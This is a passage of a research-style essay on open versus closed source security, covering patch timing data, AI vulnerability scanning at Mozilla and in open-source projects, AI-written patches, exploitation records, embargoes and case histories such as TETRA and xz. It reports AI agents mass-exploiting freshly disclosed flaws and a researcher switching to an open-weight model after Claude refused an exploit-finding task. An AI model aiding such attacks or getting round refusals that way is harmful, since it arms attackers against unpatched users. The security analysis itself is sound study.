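A flaw's lifetime mostly measures how long it took someone to find it. Schryen did not measure how fast developers repaired a flaw once they knew about it. He could find the dates of patches on vendors' sites, but the NVD records when it published an entry, which may be later than the day the flaw became public. The time between the two dates would therefore have had an error of unknown size.

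Li and Paxson later measured this error by searching about 13,600 web pages linked from the NVD for earlier mentions of each flaw. The median flaw had become public 27 days before its NVD entry. One flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely, was mentioned on a public mailing list in July 2013 but did not get an NVD entry until October 2016. Anyone who relied on the NVD dates would have concluded that many developers had fixed flaws before disclosure when they had fixed them afterwards.

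With the better dates, 78.8% of the flaws in open projects had a fix in the code by the day they became public. About a quarter of the rest, or between 5% and 6% of the total, were still unfixed 30 days later. Developers had fixed 88% of the high-severity flaws by disclosure but only 59% of the low-severity ones. For closed software, Li and Paxson cite an earlier study by Stefan Frei, in which about 30% of Windows flaws had no patch when they became public and some still had none after 180 days. The 30% is somewhat worse than the 21% in open projects, but Windows is one product, and the two studies used different methods.

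Open projects usually collect fixes and ship them with the next version, so a fix can be public before users can install it. More than half of the flaws had a fix in the code over a week before disclosure, which gave attackers watching the project a chance to study the fix. A closed vendor can keep the fix private until it releases the update.

Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes left the flaw partly unfixed and about 5% broke something else. They searched for flaws that had needed more than one fix and examined a random sample by hand. Both figures are likely to be underestimates, because the search missed any follow-up fix that did not mention the original. The typical incomplete fix took another half a year to correct.

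Overall, the records lean slightly towards open software on repair. They don't settle which kind of code has fewer flaws.

### The same code with more reviewers

In 2026, AI models increased the amount of review that code could get. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The count rose because Mozilla had begun to search the browser with AI, not because the browser had become less secure. The most productive model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150.

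Mozilla had tried language models before, but they produced so many false bug reports that checking them was impractical. In the new system, each copy of the model examines one part of the code, and when it finds a possible flaw, it writes and runs a test case. If the test does not reproduce the problem, the system drops the report. Mozilla's engineers then remove duplicates, judge the severity and write the fixes.

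Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One bug in the April fixes was about 20 years old and another was 15. A single bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox isolates the part that handles web pages from the rest. Still, hundreds of vulnerabilities had been missed even though Firefox had been open source for more than two decades, with a paid security team, automated testing and rewards for outsiders who reported flaws.

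This is evidence against the idea that Firefox had enough eyeballs before 2026, but it is weaker evidence about openness itself. Outsiders reported only 41 of the 423 bugs fixed in April, and Mozilla's own staff, using AI tools, found most of the others. A closed vendor could search its own source code the same way. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) covers the October release of Firefox 159, which fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Its related news lists a macOS update that addressed nearly 300, though the headline doesn't include how Apple found them.

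Open code also lets outsiders search it for flaws without asking permission. Anthropic has done so since late 2025 and publishes the totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), preserves the May figures, and Anthropic's dashboard gives the November figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
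| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every patch they released in that time.

Even more flaws were still waiting to be checked or reported. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms hired by Anthropic had checked 6,376. The firms judged 6,009 of those (94%) to be real, and 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says that it and the firms also lacked the capacity to report everything they had confirmed. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked.

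The low patch count exaggerates the problem somewhat. Patches take time, so recent reports would look neglected even if every project worked quickly. Some of the unchecked reports may be wrong, and maintainers may reasonably decide that a real flaw is not worth fixing. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it probably misses patches released without a public advisory. It also says its reports are adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". In a May update, it wrote that several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity.

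### One maintainer, 372 reports

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service, launched in October 2026, in which the company's strongest models scan open-source projects that apply. The reports go straight to a project's maintainers instead of waiting in the queue for human review.

Radare2, a toolkit for taking compiled programs apart, was one of the first to do so. It has more than a million lines of code, and its main developer, known as pancake, maintains it mostly alone and as a hobby. Two weeks after he applied, he received 372 reports, each with instructions for reproducing the flaw. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that he tested them all and spotted no false alarms. The project's policy was to fix and disclose known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

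His employer gave him two weeks to work on the reports. With the help of AI models, he fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. At its 2025 rate, Mozilla would have needed several months to fix that many, with a much larger staff. Anthropic had suggested a patch with each report, but pancake found that these often needed reworking. Some fixed the symptom but not the cause, others ignored an important design decision, and others missed the same mistake in nearby code. When he searched for similar mistakes himself, one report could lead to four more bugs. The list grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that only a redesign would solve. Writing the public advisories became so much work that he built a separate tool for it.

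radare2 is a hopeful case, but an unusual one. Its maintainer is an expert in exactly this kind of code, had an employer willing to pay for his time and had asked for the reports. Most maintainers of small projects have none of these advantages.

On October 1, 2026, by contrast, Google suspended payments until 2027 for reports of flaws in its open-source projects, except those about its supply chain. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid. Anyone with a model and a copy of the code can submit a report in the hope of a reward, and the recipient has to check whether it is true. If even Google suspended payments rather than sort the submissions, a volunteer project has little chance of keeping up with them.

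The quality of AI reports depends heavily on who sends them. Anthropic's reports came with tests that maintainers could run, and outsiders had checked many of them. Extra reviewers of the sort Google describes leave developers less time for real flaws, and would add nothing to N in Anderson's model.

### Can AI write the patches too?

If models could also repair the flaws they find, the backlog would soon disappear. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested whether they can, using six recent flaws in open-source programs, including Linux and Chrome. The company, which makes a password manager, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches. It discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

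| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than two thirds of the patches to fall in the first group. Most of the failed patches still left a way to attack the program. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 2.3% of the patches fixed the old flaw but added a new one, and 2.2% left the old flaw and added another. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. One program evaluated users' text as code, and the models often blocked certain characters but left the dangerous evaluator in place.

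The test was harder than everyday patching because 1Password deliberately gave the models wrong information about the flaw in some attempts. The models produced clean fixes in 15% of those attempts and in only 31% of attempts with correct information, so bad instructions explain only part of the failure. Critics later objected that the limits on cost and tools may have held the models back. The models were also older than those pancake used three months later.

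The choice of flaws matters more. In an interview, one of the study's researchers explains that the team wanted severe flaws less than two months old, so that the models could not have seen the solutions during training (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). The team also picked flaws whose repair involved several files, functions or paths through the code. Most flaws are simpler. In Li and Paxson's collection, 70% of security fixes changed a single file, and the median fix changed seven lines. The 54% failure rate therefore applies to the hardest repairs, and models probably do better on the rest.

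An attempt cost between two and three dollars, including automated checks. At the average success rate, a project would get one clean patch from about four attempts, for around ten dollars. It would then have to find out which of the four was clean, and 1Password's figures leave out that cost. Anthropic commented on the study that writing patches had outpaced checking them. It recommended running patches to test them, with experts making the final decision.

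### Has the limit moved?

Well-known open projects are now short of people who can confirm a reported flaw, choose a repair that suits the program and make sure it works. Finding flaws no longer limits their security. Anthropic had almost 32,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm had checked, and maintainers had thousands of reports without a known patch. A first draft of a patch has also become easy to write.

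Projects also keep receiving reports of new flaws after they fix the earlier ones. Before the 372 reports arrived, pancake had fixed everything that an earlier OpenAI scanning programme had found in radare2. In November 2026, half a year after Firefox 150, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found 81 more previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Each new model seems to find flaws that the previous ones missed, so projects can't expect one round of fixes to be enough.

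Publishing source code used to have the advantage that it could attract reviewers a vendor could not afford to hire. A company with closed code can now get much of that review by running a model on its own machines, without giving attackers the same code to scan. Open projects with no money for security still gain the most from openness, since outsiders can search their code for free. But additional reviewers help an open project much less when repairs fall behind, because attackers scanning the same code have time to find the unpatched flaws too.

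Schryen's conclusion about vendors fits this case. Mozilla had more than 100 people to write and review its fixes, so a sudden rise in review made Firefox safer. A neglected project with the same licence and kind of flaws may only get a longer list of known flaws. The new scanner will do little for such projects, because Anthropic designed it for those that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

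Money for repairs may help more. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security in August 2026. The grants are meant to pay for patches, automating the work, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Mozilla has already benefited from such a design. After researchers repeatedly escaped Firefox's isolation by tampering with certain shared objects, its engineers locked those objects by default. The AI models later tried many times to escape the same way, and the change stopped them.

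## Records of attacks after code, flaws and patches become public

An unrepaired flaw harms users only if someone attacks it. Publication can help attackers in several ways, which arguments about openness often confuse. Attackers can search public source code for flaws that nobody has reported. They can learn from an announcement that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. They can use a patch to find the mistake itself, even in closed software, by comparing the machine code before and after the patch.

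Only open projects publish their source code, but closed vendors also announce flaws and release patches. The NGINX case could not separate the effects of publishing code, announcing flaws and releasing patches, but researchers have tried to do so with larger records from decoy computers, antivirus programs and network alarms. These records count attempted attacks and rarely show how many succeeded.

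### Secret, published and patched flaws

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real users, so anyone who contacts it is probably looking for a way in. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied traffic recorded at 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They drew 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for signatures, patterns of data that mark an attempt to exploit a particular flaw. Because the recordings were old, they could also find attacks made before a flaw became public.

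On a simple average, a honeypot received 0.55 attacks a day on each secret flaw, 0.45 on each flaw that was public but had no patch, and 0.07 on each patched flaw. These averages depend on a few bursts of activity, so they are weak evidence that secrecy is dangerous. One period in November 2002 accounts for about three quarters of the figure for secret flaws, and one in January 2003 accounts for more than half of the figure for published flaws.

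Arora and colleagues therefore also used three methods to study how attacks changed when a flaw's status changed. The table shows the change in attacks per honeypot per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | Patching a flaw that is already public | Publishing and patching together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the group averages | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Each flaw compared with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
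| The same, allowing for time since disclosure | Rise | Fall | Rise |

All three methods show more attacks after a secret flaw becomes public, with or without a patch, although the 0.25 in the first row could easily be due to chance. Their results differ on the effect of patching a flaw that attackers already know. Such a patch protects the users who install it, but it may also help attackers who had not yet worked out how to exploit the flaw. The third method gives about 31 fewer attacks a day after patching. That number is hard to believe because the honeypots averaged less than one attack a day per flaw, so only its direction is useful.

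On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after a flaw was published with one. Arora and colleagues conclude that attackers learn from patches how to exploit flaws. Another possible reason is that vendors hurry to patch the flaws that attackers would find most attractive anyway.

Only 44 of the 328 flaws came under attack, so a few flaws could have determined any of these results. Honeypots also attract people who attack whatever they find, and they miss intruders who target a particular company.

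### Attacks before anyone knew of the flaw

An attacker who knows of a secret flaw has good reason to use it quietly. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched for past attacks of this kind in data from 11 million computers with Symantec's security software, as Dumitraș recounts in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws in Windows and Windows programs, and checked whether anyone had downloaded them before those flaws became public.

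The study found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as such. Attacks using them lasted from 19 days to 30 months before the flaws were disclosed (312 days on average, with a median of eight months). These durations are minimums, because earlier attacks may have left no trace in the data. Most of the flaws were in Microsoft and Adobe products, whose source code was secret. Keeping the code secret evidently did not stop attackers from finding these flaws and using them for months, though a study of Windows software cannot show whether open code would have done better.

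Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Afterwards, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between two and 100,000. The top of that range may be inflated, because Bilge and Dumitraș counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. But the number of different malicious files also jumped, probably because many more criminals had begun to use the same exploits.

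Rescorla compares the harm done in secret with the harm done after disclosure. In these records, attacks were usually far more common after disclosure. But an attack on a few carefully chosen victims may do more damage per victim, and none of these records measure damage.

The greatest weakness of all such data is that they leave out undetected attacks. Bilge and Dumitraș missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, mainly because their method could not follow attacks through websites, documents or files that changed with every copy. Even the analysts' list contains only flaws that someone eventually noticed. If an intruder uses a flaw sparingly and never gets caught, the flaw appears in no database. Comparisons of secret and public flaws therefore make secrecy look safer than it is, by an unknown amount.

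### Telling everyone or telling the maker first

The alternative to coordinated disclosure is full disclosure, in which the finder announces the flaw to everyone at once. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws disclosed in these two ways. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a network and raise an alert when traffic matches a known signature.

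After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same as for flaws reported to the maker first. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that publicity pushed firms to protect themselves faster, after which attackers moved on to other flaws. This is plausible, but alerts don't record why attackers stopped.

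The researchers declined to conclude that private reporting is better. Even if private reporting and public disclosure lead to the same number of attacks, they may not do equal harm. An attack in the first few days is likely to reach more unprotected machines, so the same number of attempts could lead to more break-ins.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were coming out at the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers may deliberately attack when security staff are overloaded. If they are right, full disclosure carries more risk now that AI models produce reports faster than maintainers can handle them.

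### Attacks on open and closed software

Five years earlier, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College used the same kind of data to ask whether attackers exploit open software more than closed. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he had two years of alerts, about 400 million in total, from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. He matched them to flaws in the NVD and sorted the affected programs by hand into open and closed.

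Ransbotham treated an exploit like a new technology that spreads through a population. A common curve for this kind of spread is

F(t) = P / (1 + exp(−r(t − d)))

where F(t) is the share of firms that have seen an attack by day t, P is the share that eventually see one, r is how quickly the attacks spread and d is the day on which half of that eventual share has seen one. Attacks that start earlier have a lower d, and attacks that reach more firms have a higher P.

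Ransbotham found that attacks on open software came about three days sooner and eventually reached about 50% more of their potential targets. HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010) describes the 50% as a difference in how often attacks occurred rather than how many targets they reached. LinuxInsider quotes him as finding a higher risk of exploitation, faster and wider spread, and more attempts.

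In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), the security researcher Dave Aitel, who had earlier criticized Swire's paper, rejected this conclusion. He argued that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the result. The huge number of alerts does little to prevent this, because millions of them may concern the same flaw.

Aitel also pointed out that Microsoft releases many patches on the same day, so an attacker needs an exploit for only one of the flaws to break into unpatched machines. Open projects tend to release each fix when it is ready, which gives attackers a new opening each time. Closed software could therefore have fewer attacks per flaw even if its users were in just as much danger. This seems the more serious objection, since more data of the same kind would not remove it.

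Finally, he complained that the study ignored zero-days and relied on intrusion alerts. An alert system can miss attacks it has no signature for. Ransbotham found that attacks increased once a signature was available, and suggested that attackers studied the signatures to learn about the flaws. Some of the increase may have come from systems detecting attacks they had previously missed.

The three-day difference is also small compared with the errors of several weeks that Li and Paxson found in the NVD's dates. If Ransbotham relied on those dates, and entries for open software were delayed more than entries for closed software, attacks on open software would seem to come sooner than they did.

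Ransbotham did not claim that open software was less secure overall. Xakep (2010) lists his reasons: reviewers may catch more flaws in open software before its release, those that remain may be less important, and public code helps people write patches as well as exploits. The programs also do different jobs, which may make some flaws easier to exploit. In the abstract of a later paper, *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, he proposed that open code could improve security before release and weaken it afterwards.

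The honeypot study is a rough check. In that sample, attackers attempted to exploit 13% of the flaws from open-source vendors and 13% of those from companies listed on the stock market. Arora and colleagues had too few attacked flaws to rule out a moderate difference. The two studies give some reason to think that public code speeds up attacks on known flaws, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

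### Most flaws are never attacked

Attackers ignore nearly all known flaws. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research in which web attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in vulnerability databases. The paper's explanation is that writing an exploit takes a lot of work, while reusing one takes little.

In their model, an exploit still works after t days on

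N · θ · exp(−λt)

machines, where N is the number of possible targets, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start and λ is the rate at which owners install patches. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take more than six months. If it takes 180 days, λ is about 0.013 per day, and half of the machines are still vulnerable after 54 days. An attacker who has a working exploit can therefore keep using it for months before a new one is worth the expense.

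The model predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues report that Symantec's records of two million attack signatures support these predictions. The first prediction also supports Aitel's point about bundled patches. The model does not cover spies and other attackers who tailor their attacks to a particular victim.

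Other counts are also low. Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often* describes an analysis of 2,694 flaws in 54 open-source projects. Exploit code had been published for 89 of the flaws (3.3%), though the share was at least one in ten in the most heavily targeted projects. In July 2026, the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Many of those flaws were recent, so the share may grow.

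Publishing a typical flaw therefore leads to no known attacks, and most of the danger comes from a small minority of flaws. In this model, the cost of writing an exploit is what holds mass attackers back, but AI reduces that cost. If it falls far enough, attackers can afford to exploit many flaws they would previously have left alone.

### From disclosure to attack

The time before an attack has not always shortened. Attackers and researchers produced 53 exploits in 2010 for flaws that Microsoft had fixed in its monthly updates, but only seven in 2013, according to Microsoft figures cited in Lemos's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*. More recent figures show the opposite trend.

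| Flaws examined | Share attacked soon after disclosure |
|---|---|
| Exploited flaws disclosed in 2008–2011, without zero-days (Bilge and Dumitraș) | 42% within 30 days |
| 50 notable flaws from 2022 (Rapid7) | 56% within 7 days |
| Exploited flaws, third quarter of 2026 (Rapid7) | 71% within 7 days |

The security company Rapid7 (2023) reported that first-week exploitation rose 87% between 2020 and 2022, which implies a share of about 30% in 2020. Pogorelec (2026) gives the newest figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The three samples differ too much to calculate a trend. For example, Rapid7 chose its 2022 flaws because they were prominent, and prominent flaws attract attackers.

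Users patch much more slowly. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) found that when an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable computers that had been patched was at most 14%. Moody's reported in October 2026 that the median time to patch a flaw attackers were known to be using was 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

AI can now do much of the work of turning a patch into an attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that giving vendors the customary 90 days to prepare a patch no longer makes sense, partly because the first person to find a flaw is no longer likely to be the only one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery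 and exploitation.

Attackers can exploit flaws within days of their disclosure. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, describes an attack in autumn 2026 in which someone directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim less than four hours after they started. The campaign reached 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries.

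In the second case, details of two serious flaws in PHP, an open-source language that runs most websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the patch came out, so even users who installed it immediately would have been exposed during that time.

Faster exploitation of patches is a problem for both open and closed software, and it strengthens the case for automatic updates in both. Open projects have the added problem that their fixes often become visible before users can install them.

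### Embargoes on public code

Developers often agree to an embargo, under which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until a patch is ready. This is hard when the developers work in public. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, studied Firefox, whose developers added security fixes to the public code before releasing them to users. The descriptions of these fixes linked to bug reports that outsiders could not open, which revealed that the fixes concerned security. On 260 of the 300 days studied, an attacker could have identified such a fix before its release.

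In 2026, a similar leak ended the embargo on Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel. *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026) recounts how a researcher called _SiCk spotted the fix in the public code after others had already noticed it. He published the flaw as "Copy Fail 2", and for a short time readers could easily mistake it for a different flaw.

Some fixes stay in this state for much longer. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the security researcher Roi Nisimi describes projects that fixed a flaw in their development code but never added the fix to the version people use. The note attached to the change often named the security advisory, so he could search for such cases automatically, and he says he has found thousands. Some may be harmless, but in the others attackers can read the fix for a flaw that users still have.

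Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that AI agents make even a hint of a flaw dangerous. In his account, quoted in Willison (2026), OCaml developers shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw the patch fixed. He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code. The timing could be a coincidence, since scanners test websites for common flaws all the time.

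His own experiment is better evidence. He told AI agents roughly what the flaw was about, and they found it. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, because Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task. He says he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch was available (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). The experiment involved only one flaw and one researcher who knew there was something to find, but an attacker who has heard a rumour is in much the same position.

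Maintainers disagree about embargoes. On a security mailing list, Willy (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while anyone else may find the same flaw. He now merges fixes, removes unnecessary details from their descriptions and publishes a release. In Rescorla's terms, he believes the chance of rediscovery is now too high to justify waiting.

Stanley (2026) replied that public AI services are slow and expensive. He compared saying that someone else could find a flaw with the same model to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. He still advises colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes. His objection is strongest when attackers have to search a whole program, and weaker once they know where to look from a rumour or a public fix, as in Madhavapeddy's experiment.

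InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster. Doing so depends on maintainers having time. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said on Hacker News that his project had received over 40 security reports in a month, after about 20 in its first ten years. He also now waits three to four weeks for a CVE number instead of two or three days, so he releases fixes without one. Users who rely on those numbers to decide what to install may hear about the fixes late.

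Some companies have chosen more secrecy instead. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes private groups that collect flaws found by AI, prepare fixes under embargo and give them to paying subscribers or approved members before releasing them to the public. These recipients can protect themselves before attackers see the patch, while everyone else receives it when attackers do, even though the program's source code is open.

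## Case histories of systems that were opened, closed or leaked

Records of attacks combine thousands of flaws in systems that differ in many ways besides openness. A case history follows one system, so it can show how secrecy or publication led to a particular result. It also leads readers to guess what would have happened if the owner had chosen the opposite policy, and some of these guesses are much more reliable than others.

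### TETRA: a weakness that users could not see

Most of the world's police forces use radios built to TETRA, a standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed in the 1990s. ETSI published the standard but kept its four ciphers secret. Only radio makers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see them, according to Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

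TEA1, one of the TETRA ciphers, takes an 80-bit key but effectively uses only 32 bits. This reduces the number of possible keys from about 10²⁴, far too many for an eavesdropper to try, to about 4.3 billion. According to Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023), researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue discovered this by taking apart the software of a Motorola radio bought on eBay. They could break the encryption in one minute on an ordinary laptop. Crypto Museum adds that a laptop from 1998 needed 12 hours, so an amateur could have broken the cipher for most of the time it has existed.

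The researchers told the Dutch government about the TETRA vulnerabilities in December 2021 and went public in July 2023, which gave manufacturers a year and a half to prepare updates (dates from Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*). ETSI rejected the word "backdoor", but later in 2023 decided to publish the ciphers.

Unlike the secrecy in Anderson's model, TETRA's did not slow attackers and defenders equally. One of the cipher's developers said the shorter key was a condition of export approval, and Crypto Museum notes that the short key was clearly visible in the specification. Anyone who had signed the agreement could therefore have known about the weakness, while the police forces and companies that relied on the radios could not.

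If ETSI had published TEA1 in the 1990s, some cryptographer would almost certainly have noticed the short key. The weakness might still have gone unfixed, because export rules might have prevented a stronger cipher and police forces don't replace their radios often. But buyers would at least have known to add their own encryption or keep sensitive conversations off the radio.

Nobody knows how much harm the secrecy did. The Hacker News' *TETRA:BURST* (2023) found no conclusive evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but someone who only listens to a radio signal leaves no trace. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a study of another of the four ciphers, names two other secret ETSI designs that also turned out to be weak.

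### HAWK: a flaw found before anyone relied on the design

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses new ciphers through public contests, in which designers submit their work and others try to break it. HAWK was a candidate in a contest for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is authentic. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack.

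Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers intended, and short keys were much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No products used HAWK, so none had to change.

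Publication helped the attack. The model started with a long review of the literature, which included papers showing that HAWK would be easier to break if someone found a certain hidden symmetry. The researcher guiding the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography.

If the designers had kept HAWK secret, outsiders would probably still have obtained it eventually from products already in use, as they did with TETRA, because every device that checks a signature has to contain the method. But the good outcome also depended partly on timing. Two years of human review had missed the flaw, and if NIST had approved HAWK before a model capable of finding it existed, the same attack would have affected a standard already in use.

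AI developers can't easily copy this procedure. A cipher's designers can publish a specification years before anyone depends on it, but a developer that publishes a model's weights also releases the finished product. To get outside review before release, it has to give reviewers private access.

### The NIST curves: suspicion about a missing explanation

Much of the web's security relies on a few elliptic curves, mathematical objects that NIST published in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had derived each curve from a "seed", an arbitrary number that a scrambling function turns into part of the curve. Anyone could check that a curve matched its seed, but the NSA had not explained where the seeds came from. If it secretly knew of a class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

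The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator. Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. They mainly argued that the class of weak curves would have to be so large that someone outside the NSA would have found it within 25 years. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda repeated this argument in 2023 in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, and offered the bounty to settle the matter. The best lead was a story that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence about deserving a raise.

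The story was wrong. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that the seeds came from timestamps. The NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and used its output. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the procedure and getting the same seeds.

He also worked out how much room the NSA would have had to cheat. The clock readings come from 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. The cheating method two cryptographers had suggested relied on about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody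 has explained the gaps.

The missing explanation damaged trust, but it hid nothing dangerous, and the curves were just as strong before October 2026 as after. If the NSA had published its method in 2000, the theory that the seeds were hand-picked would have had little support. This is the safest of the guesses about how opposite policies would have turned out, because the same information did rule out the suggested method of cheating when it was finally published.

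The NSA may not have been able to publish it, though. By the time people asked, the employees involved had forgotten the details, and they found no archived copy. Likewise, an AI developer that kept no reliable record of its training could not later show users what went into a model.

### xz: sabotage in an open project

xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its overworked volunteer maintainer, and eventually gained the authority to publish new versions. The version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that could give its owner control of servers running it.

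Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, exposed the backdoor on a public security mailing list on March 29, 2024. He had noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable versions that most servers use.

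This case supports both sides. The project's openness let a stranger whom nobody had met become a maintainer, and it also let Freund, another stranger, investigate when something seemed wrong. But Freund became suspicious because of a delay, not from reading the code, and for five weeks nobody else who might have read it raised the alarm. The saboteur had also hidden the attack where people were unlikely to look. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data, and the instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public repository.

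To plant the xz backdoor in a closed company's software as an insider, Jia Tan would have had to get hired. That is a real obstacle, but attackers can also break in. In 2020, intruders slipped malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a maker of closed network-management software. About 18,000 organisations received it, and it went unnoticed for months. If xz had been closed, Freund would have noticed the same slow logins but had a harder time finding the cause, and he might have given up. But he might also have missed a slightly faster backdoor in the open version. The case is therefore weak evidence about which kind of project is safer from saboteurs.

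### Cal.com: closing the code because of AI

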